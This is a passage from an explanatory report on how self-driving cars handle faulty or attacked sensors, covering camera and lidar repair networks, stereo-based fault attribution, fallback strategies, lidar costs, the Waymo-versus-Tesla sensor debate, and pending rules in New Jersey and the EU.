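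The network learns to make larger corrections when the camera image is bad. It does not use a second sensor to decide when to apply the repair. In one of the camera's feature layers, the correction was about 4% as large as the features on clean images, and 16 to 19% as large under two kinds of image noise.

Thai's team tested the method on KITTI-C, a version of the KITTI benchmark with 20 artificial corruptions at five strengths each. The table shows the Focals Conv-F detector's average precision in detecting cars.

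| Corruption | No repair | Camera repair | Lidar repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.92 | 85.84 | 86.17 | 86.02 |
| Snow | 34.56 | 54.65 | 38.77 | 54.70 |
| Rain | 41.99 | 61.70 | 46.82 | 62.17 |
| Fog | 45.08 | 61.25 | 47.19 | 60.26 |
| Gaussian noise, lidar | 81.45 | 79.86 | 82.52 | 82.45 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 81.37 | 80.82 | 79.85 | 81.66 |
| Average of all 20 | 73.65 | 76.39 | 74.48 | 77.01 |

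The gains in bad weather are impressive, but camera repair alone made detection worse on 10 of the 20 corruptions, and most of those 10 affected the lidar. Lidar repair alone made it worse on two, both camera noise. Training both branches together improved detection on all 20. A likely reason is that a branch trained alone never encountered corruption in the other sensor during training. If so, engineers should test a camera repair with corrupted lidar data before adding it to a fusion system.

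The joint version was less consistent on nuScenes, where the team paired it with MoME, a fusion detector designed to cope with sensor failures. Average performance over 21 corruptions rose from 62.23 to 63.23, but performance fell on 10 of them, each time by less than half a point. Performance on clean data fell from 71.19 to 70.65. All the weather and noise was artificial, and a detector that gains 20 points in simulated snow may gain much less in real snow, as the haze experiments in *Delving into Cascaded Instability* showed.

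Thai and colleagues say their method repairs evidence that is still present and doesn't reconstruct a missing sensor. When the lidar's field of view shrank, repair raised MoME's score from 48.20 to 50.50. When the lidar failed completely, the score fell from 42.40 to 42.08 with repair.

### Finding the bad sensor with stereo cameras

Attribution means working out which sensor is at fault. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing distances from lidar with distances from pairs of cameras. An object's shift between the two camera views, called the disparity, equals fb/z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and z is the distance to the object.

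*Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that stereo cameras and lidar can both measure distance without first recognising the object. Their measurements are therefore easier to compare than two lists of detected objects. In Zhang's tests with a lidar and two cameras, comparing detected objects caught at most 65% of the attacks, while comparing disparities point by point caught 99.9%. Both figures are for detecting that some sensor in the set was attacked.

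The method needs a third camera to identify the bad sensor. The leftmost camera is the reference, and the software pairs it with each of the other sensors to make three disparity maps. It then compares the maps two at a time. If too many points differ, it marks that comparison as a mismatch.

| Bad sensor | Lidar against camera 1 | Lidar against camera 2 | Camera 1 against camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
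| None | Match | Match | Match |
| Lidar | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Camera 1 | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Camera 2 | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Reference camera | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Each case has its own pattern. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate per comparison, the method correctly identified the attacked sensor in 98.15% of attacks. The method doesn't need RACF's assumption because it can identify a bad lidar as well as a bad camera.

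In larger systems, the method appears to need fewer sensors than the counting rule. Zhang's team proves that a system with five cameras and one lidar can identify three bad sensors, while the counting rule requires seven sensors to correct three. But the proof assumes that every comparison involving a bad sensor produces a mismatch, so bad sensors never agree with one another. The counting rule works even if an attacker makes them agree.

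The method also misses small corruptions. Zhang's main camera tests used bright spots that covered roughly a quarter of the image or more. When a spot covered between 5% and 15%, the method rarely detected it. The pedestrian at 40 m covers less than 0.1% of the image. The method can also miss small distance errors, because it treats two disparities as different only if they differ by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. With two of the example cameras 30 cm apart, the disparity falls only from 10.3 pixels at 40 m to 7.6 at 54 m, so the method would miss even a 14 m error.

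Zhang and colleagues reply that small spots barely reduce a detector's average precision, so the car doesn't need to detect them. This is a weak defence, since an average over thousands of vehicles can stay high while the detector misses the one pedestrian the car needs to avoid. Zhang's later thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), also undermines it. Zhang attacked two stereo-camera detectors and found that the loss of precision did not correspond to the loss of driving safety.

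### Accept, repair, switch, slow down, stop

These methods suggest that a car with a doubtful camera reading should start with the mildest response the evidence supports and move to a stronger one if that fails.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Accept the reading | The camera's self-check finds nothing, and any residual is normal for that object and distance |
| Repair it | The damage is brief or partial, the camera still has usable data, and the repaired value agrees with another sensor |
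| Switch sensor | The car knows which sensor is bad, and a working one measures the same thing |
| Drive in a degraded mode | The sensors disagree and the car can't tell which is right, or no spare source remains for something it needs |
| Stop | The remaining sensors can't show that the path is clear, even at low speed |

RACF already calculates the residual between its final output and the lidar, which is one of the signals needed to decide when to move from repair to switching. If the residual is still large after the repair, either the repair has failed or the lidar is wrong, and more repair won't settle which. How long the repair has been running also matters, because a forecast that covers a third of a second can't justify three seconds of normal driving.

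Switching sensors works only if the software can drive using the remaining ones. Thai's comparison includes published results in which the TransFusion detector's score falls from 66.9 to 0 when the lidar fails, although all its cameras still work. MoME still scores 42.40 without lidar because its designers trained it for such failures. It scores 63.20 when it loses camera views instead. Switching also cannot replace information that only the camera provides, such as the colour of a traffic light.

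In a degraded mode, the car should go no faster than it can stop within the distance it trusts. If that distance is D, the system's delay is t and the braking deceleration is a, the speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D

With a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car may drive at up to 10.7 m/s if its sensors are reliable to 15 m, and at up to 5.3 m/s if they are reliable to 5 m.

Slowing down can also give the car time to resolve the doubt. In the muddy-lens example, the pedestrian comes fully into view at 20 m, which leaves a car at 15 m/s less than a tenth of a second to react. If a radar echo at 40 m makes the car brake at 4 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, it reaches that speed 24 m from the pedestrian. When the pedestrian comes into view, the car needs only about 8 m to stop, so it has more than a second to confirm what the camera shows.

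The responses need different thresholds because their mistakes differ in severity. A needless repair may add a few centimetres of error, whereas a needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash. The threshold should also depend on where the damage is, since mud over the kerb needs a response sooner than the same amount of mud over the sky. The car should need a longer run of good readings to return to normal driving than the run of bad readings that made it slow down. Otherwise, it will keep switching between the two as the readings fluctuate.

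The rules for driverless cars now require a final fallback. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). If nobody is available to take over, or the person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists a May 2026 draft that used this wording in place of "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table. The newer term is more accurate, because a stationary car can still be in danger.

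A stop is most dangerous where other drivers don't expect one, such as in a motorway lane, in a tunnel or just past a bend, or where the car blocks a railway crossing. A driver following at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If the fog that made the car ahead stop also hides it until the driver is 60 m away, the driver will hit it at about 27 m/s. In such places, creeping to a lay-by with hazard lights on is usually safer than stopping at once, if the car can still sense the way there.

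The car therefore has to begin its fallback before it loses its last useful sensor. At 5 m/s, the car takes 40 seconds to reach a lay-by 200 m away. RACF's forecast would run out in the first third of a second, so the car needs another working sensor for almost the whole trip.

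## What each approach costs, and what cars on the road carry

A spare sensor adds to the cost of every car that carries it. The maker pays for the part, its mount and wiring, and a computer that can handle the extra data. The owner pays for electricity, cleaning, calibration and repairs. Single-camera repair adds nothing to the outside of the car, but it needs processing power, training images with dirt and damage, and extensive testing. It also adds delay, and the car loses time by running in a degraded mode whenever the repair isn't good enough to rely on.

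Hardware costs grow with the number of cars, whereas developing and testing a repair program costs about the same for a thousand cars as for a million. Tesla has millions of cars on the road and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a few thousand, so their opposite choices aren't surprising.

### What a lidar costs per kilometre

Lidar used to be too expensive for an ordinary car. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* ("Tesla is trapped in pure vision"; Eastland, 2026) puts the price of a 64-beam unit at $75,000 in 2015 and 2016, when Tesla settled on cameras. According to the article, the Chinese carmaker BYD now pays 1,400 to 2,000 yuan (about $200 to $286 at 7 yuan to the dollar) for RoboSense's EM4 lidar, or 3,000 to 5,000 yuan for a set with an added processing chip.

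These prices come from an opinion piece hostile to Tesla, not from a company filing, and they are special terms for one very large buyer. The direction is much more certain than the exact figures. Waymo (2026) also credits its cheaper lidar partly to costs falling sharply across the industry over five years, as lidar spread to consumer cars. It adds that radar chips have become cheaper and that its new camera costs no more than a conventional car camera, but it gives no prices. When Waymo announced the system in 2024, The Robot Report noted that the company hadn't said what its vehicles cost to make.

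The table spreads the purchase price over 400,000 km for a robotaxi's working life and 120,000 km for a private car driven 12,000 km a year for ten years. The $2,000 is a round figure for a full set of extra sensors with mounts and wiring.

| Extra sensors | Price | Robotaxi, 400,000 km | Private car, 120,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 64-beam lidar, 2015–16 | $75,000 | 18.8 cents/km | 62.5 cents/km |
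| One EM4 lidar | $286 | 0.07 cents/km | 0.24 cents/km |
| Four EM4 lidars | $1,143 | 0.29 cents/km | 0.95 cents/km |
| Full set, assumed | $2,000 | 0.5 cents/km | 1.7 cents/km |

A robotaxi company can easily afford half a cent per kilometre. The private owner pays more than three times as much. If the owner uses driver assistance for only a quarter of those 120,000 km, the cost of the full set rises to 6.7 cents per assisted kilometre.

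The total cost across all its cars also matters to a carmaker. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas. Putting $2,000 of sensors on each would have cost about $6.4 billion, and a single $286 lidar on each about $0.9 billion. The same $2,000 set on 4,000 robotaxis would cost $8 million.

### Costs after the purchase

If the extra sensors and their computing draw 100 watts, a city car that averages 30 km/h would use an extra 3.3 watt-hours per kilometre, which costs about 0.07 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity would then cost as much as the EM4 lidar itself. A repair network that draws an extra 100 watts would cost the same to run.

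Servicing can easily cost more than either. If two of a robotaxi's lidars break during its working life, and a workshop charges an assumed $500 each time to fit and align a new one, the replacements add 0.39 cents per kilometre, more than five times the cost of the original part. On that assumption, a lidar's price alone is a poor guide to the cost of owning one.

Both approaches need clean sensors. Waymo (2024) says its cars spend long periods outdoors with nobody to wipe them, so it gave each sensor some way to stay clear and can change the cleaning equipment for colder climates. A camera-only car arguably needs cleaning more, since it has no other kind of sensor to fall back on. Wiping mud off the lens also restores the real view of a pedestrian the mud was hiding.

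Testing is probably the largest cost of single-camera repair, and the cost per car varies widely with fleet size. To be 95% confident that a repair program hides a visible pedestrian less than once per million kilometres, engineers would need about 3 million km of test driving without a single case. With a test driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 30 km/h, wages alone come to $2 million. That is 62 cents per car for 3.2 million Teslas, but $500 per car for 4,000 robotaxis. An update to the program may require repeating the test. Fusion software also needs testing, so redundant sensors don't avoid this cost.

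A robotaxi that slows from 15 to 10 m/s in degraded mode takes 33 seconds longer to cover each kilometre, which costs 18.5 cents if an hour of the car's time is worth $20. The $2,000 sensor set would pay for itself if it let the car avoid slowing down on about 2.7% of its distance. It probably would in a place with snow, road salt and low winter sun, but it might not in a dry city with well-kept cars.

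### Twenty-three sensors or eight cameras

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which together cover the car's surroundings up to 500 m away, according to the company's 2024 post. Electrek reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and puts the overall reduction in sensors at 42%.

| Sensors | Waymo, fifth generation | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla |
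|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Tesla's cars have eight cameras, according to Eastland. Tesla dropped radar and then, in 2022, ultrasonic sensors, and none of its production cars has lidar, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

Waymo could remove cameras because each one now records far more detail. Waymo's new image sensor has 17 megapixels, compared with 1.2 for the example camera in the muddy-lens case. With the same field of view, the pedestrian at 40 m would appear about 216 pixels tall instead of 58. In practice, Waymo uses some of that resolution to cover a wider area with each camera. The extra pixels would help in haze or at long range, but not where solid mud covers the lens.

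Waymo argues that a driverless car must keep perceiving its surroundings when a camera can't. Lidar provides its own light, so it works on an unlit road, and radar measures distance and speed in rain and snow. Waymo says it has improved the lidar's view through heavy motorway spray. Short-range lidars duplicate the cameras' coverage close to the car and measure distance to within centimetres, which matters beside a cyclist or an opening car door. Waymo bases its argument partly on the rare events its cars have met in nearly 200 million miles without a driver.

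Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued in an August 2026 talk that cameras alone could at best roughly match a human driver, though he granted that people drive with only their eyes. TechRadar covered the talk in *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*.

The strongest part of this case is that a robotaxi has no driver. A supervised car already has a backup when mud covers the camera, because the driver can look through the windscreen. Drivers are slow to react and often inattentive, but they don't depend on the camera's lens. In a robotaxi, a safety driver paid $20 an hour costs 67 cents per kilometre at 30 km/h. If the $2,000 sensor set allows a company to remove that driver, it pays for itself within 100 hours, or about 3,000 km.

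Waymo's posts don't show how much the extra sensors contribute to its performance in poor visibility. For example, they give no detection rates with the cameras blocked. The Apollo tests showed that a fusion system with several kinds of sensor can still fail when one is faulty, so a list of sensors is weak evidence by itself that a car can tolerate a fault.

According to DonanımHaber, Tesla's Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that companies relying on lidar would fail. In 2022 he argued that general self-driving had to be based on cameras and neural networks, and in 2025 he claimed that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their readings conflict with the cameras'.

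The cost argument against lidar was very strong when a unit cost as much as an expensive car, but it is much weaker now. Eastland notes that BYD's Seagull, which sells for about 90,000 yuan, is available with lidar, and a 2,000-yuan unit would be about 2% of that price.

Tesla still has an advantage in scale. It has millions of cars that can supply camera footage, and it can spread the cost of training and testing over all of them. Adding lidar now would also mean collecting new data, because Tesla has no matching lidar data for the drives it has already recorded. Eastland claims that Tesla's ten billion miles of camera-only data would become useless, and that retraining would take two or three years. "Useless" is surely too strong, because the footage could still train the camera side of a fusion system.

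Musk's point about conflicting readings is stronger than his critics usually allow. Early radar software could mistake a discarded drinks can for an obstacle, and a car that trusted every such reading would keep braking needlessly. In the earlier example with one false radar report per thousand frames, the camera was right in 98% of the relevant disagreements.

However, removing the radar doesn't make the camera more accurate. Eastland gives the example of a concrete pipe that has fallen onto a concrete road. In poor light the camera may miss the pipe because it looks like the road, while a lidar detects its shape. A camera-only car has no conflicting readings to resolve, but it may drive into the pipe. The better remedy for conflict between sensors is software that accounts for when each one tends to be wrong. Eastland says that Huawei, which also makes driving systems, cut hard braking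 by 70% in one version of its fusion software. If that figure is right, companies can reduce conflict through engineering, though it doesn't show that they have solved the problem.

### Small animals at night

On 3 October 2026, Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Musk wrote that the main remaining problem was not running over pets that are hard to see at night. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes him as saying that Tesla was "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

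Tesla's robotaxi service now closes at 11 p.m., an hour earlier than when it started in June 2025, when people could request rides from 6 a.m. to midnight. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* contrasts this with Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, which operate around the clock. It isn't clear that the cameras are the reason for Tesla's shorter hours. OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* points out that Musk gave no figures and didn't say whether the 11 p.m. limit depended on this work. It also notes that NHTSA's investigation concerns supervised FSD, not the Austin robotaxis.

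The problem itself is easy to calculate. A kitten 15 cm tall and 30 cm long at 40 m covers about 5 × 10 pixels in the example camera. Light arrives as photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. Suppose the kitten reflects 10% more light than the road:

| Average photons per pixel | Difference between kitten and road | Random variation per pixel | Difference relative to noise, over 50 pixels |
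|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 7 times |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 times |

With 100 photons per pixel, the kitten should stand out once software averages its pixels, but with four it could easily be a random fluctuation. Combining ten frames raises the last figure to about 4.5, but the car travels 5 m in the third of a second this takes. The software also has to follow the kitten from frame to frame, and real asphalt has patches and stains of about the kitten's size.

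IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) reports Musk's claim that cameras can see well in the dark once AI has analysed the photon counts. This is plausible on a dimly lit street, where an ordinary image processor may discard faint differences that a neural network could use. The analysis can't help where too few photons reach the camera. Headlights add photons, and OKDIARIO reports that a footnote in NHTSA's letter treats darkness as a condition that headlights can address.

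Lidar doesn't need street lighting or colour contrast to detect an obstacle. Eastland reports that Huawei's latest unit can detect an obstacle 15 cm high from 120 m away, which would be ample for a kitten, though this is a performance claim, not an independent test. Even a good lidar doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid an animal. IT之家 notes that a Waymo killed a cat late one night in 2025, and that in September of that year a Tesla robotaxi hit a dog that had run into the road. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. Two incidents are too few to show which set of sensors is better at avoiding animals.

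### Why the crash records don't settle the argument

More crash data wouldn't settle it either, because the two fleets differ in much more than their sensors. Waymo locates its cars by matching sensor data to detailed custom maps, as Automotive Dive describes, while Tesla doesn't depend on such maps. The companies also use different software, serve different cities and drive at different hours.

Differences in the time of day when fleets drive can alone reverse a comparison of their crash rates. Suppose two fleets both have 1 crash per million km by day and 3 at night. A fleet that does 30% of its driving at night averages 1.6 crashes per million km, while one that does 5% averages 1.1. The first fleet would look 45% worse, even though the two are equally safe in the same conditions.

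Supervision distorts the figures in the other direction. If a driver takes over before a supervised Tesla hits a pedestrian, no crash appears in the record. The crash rate therefore measures the car and driver together, and is weak evidence of what the cameras missed. Counting takeovers doesn't fully solve this, because nervous drivers also take over when the car would have stopped by itself.

Tesla's driverless fleet is also still small. By 10 October 2026 it had more than 300 Cybercab robotaxis in Austin, eight times as many as a month earlier, according to OKDIARIO. If 300 cars each drove 200 km a day, they would cover 1.8 million km in 30 days. Even if they averaged one serious crash per million km, they would have none in about one month out of six by chance.

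A fairer test would change only the sensors. A company that uses lidar could train a second version of its software for cameras alone, then test both versions on the same streets in the same weather. It could also replay its recorded drives without the lidar and radar data and count the pedestrians its existing software no longer detects. That would measure how much the existing system depends on those sensors, but not how well a camera-only system could do, because software trained with lidar may fail completely without it, as the TransFusion detector did.

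### Rules in New Jersey and Europe

The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would create a three-year pilot programme for cars that can drive without a human. Besides cameras, each car would need "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while it comes to a safe stop. Lidar and radar are the obvious way to comply, though the bill names neither. Tesla's camera-only cars wouldn't qualify. Eastland wrongly says that the bill makes lidar compulsory, which is another reason to be cautious about that article's prices.

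Under the counting rule, two spare sensors that both measure distance are a reasonable minimum for stopping the car after its cameras fail, because the car can still detect if one is wrong. The bill also requires the state's transport commissioner to keep the cars off the road in extreme weather, so the spare sensors would mainly help with sudden mud, glare or a broken camera.

Before removing the driver, a company would also have to show 50,000 miles of testing in the intended conditions and 50,000 miles on New Jersey roads without a major incident that was the car's fault. Even 50,000 miles with no major incidents would only show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once every 17,000 miles. A hardware rule is a crude substitute for better evidence, but this mileage can't provide much evidence either.

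DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* reports that Andrew Zwicker, the physicist and state senator who sponsors the bill, told The Verge he is not against Tesla. He thinks there isn't yet enough evidence that one kind of sensor with software can handle what people can. A fair objection is that a fixed list of sensors could exclude a better future camera system, and could approve a car whose fusion software hardly uses its radar.

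The bill is still a proposal. The Senate's transportation committee backed it unanimously, according to New Jersey Monitor's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026). It then went to the budget committee, and Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types* reports that it was still there in early November. The companion bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 1 June, according to FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026).

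A rule could instead set a required result. Eastland describes Chinese requirements from June 2026 for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. At 120 km/h, such a car must detect what is ahead from at least 130 m away, even in rain, fog or glare. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 93 m, which leaves about 1.1 seconds before the brakes must act. The rules reportedly also forbid relying on a single kind of signal, so they set a hardware condition as well as a required result. The US transport department's September 2026 strategy creates no binding duties but announces work on performance standards for automated driving, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

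The European decision, unlike New Jersey's, concerns supervised driver assistance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 under an exemption for new technology, then asked the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*, the exemption requires a comparable level of safety.

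Tesla had indicated there would be a vote on 6 October. The draft agenda for that day listed 25 minutes of further discussion instead, as UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reports. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The seven countries that had accepted the system by then represented only about 12% of that population.

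Support for EU approval grew during the autumn. Germany's transport minister came out in favour, and Tesla offered to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting countries to 12, three short of the minimum (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The vote hadn't taken place by 1 December. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026) lists 15 December as a possible date and gives the system's new name as Tesla Assisted Driving.

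Nordic officials who had doubts about Tesla's FSD in the spring were concerned mainly with how it drives, not how many sensors it has. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, citing emails that Reuters obtained, reports that a Swedish official was surprised the system could exceed the speed limit. A Finnish official questioned hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads, and others asked how the car would deal with moose. A Danish official, however, was impressed by how it handled rush hour in Copenhagen.
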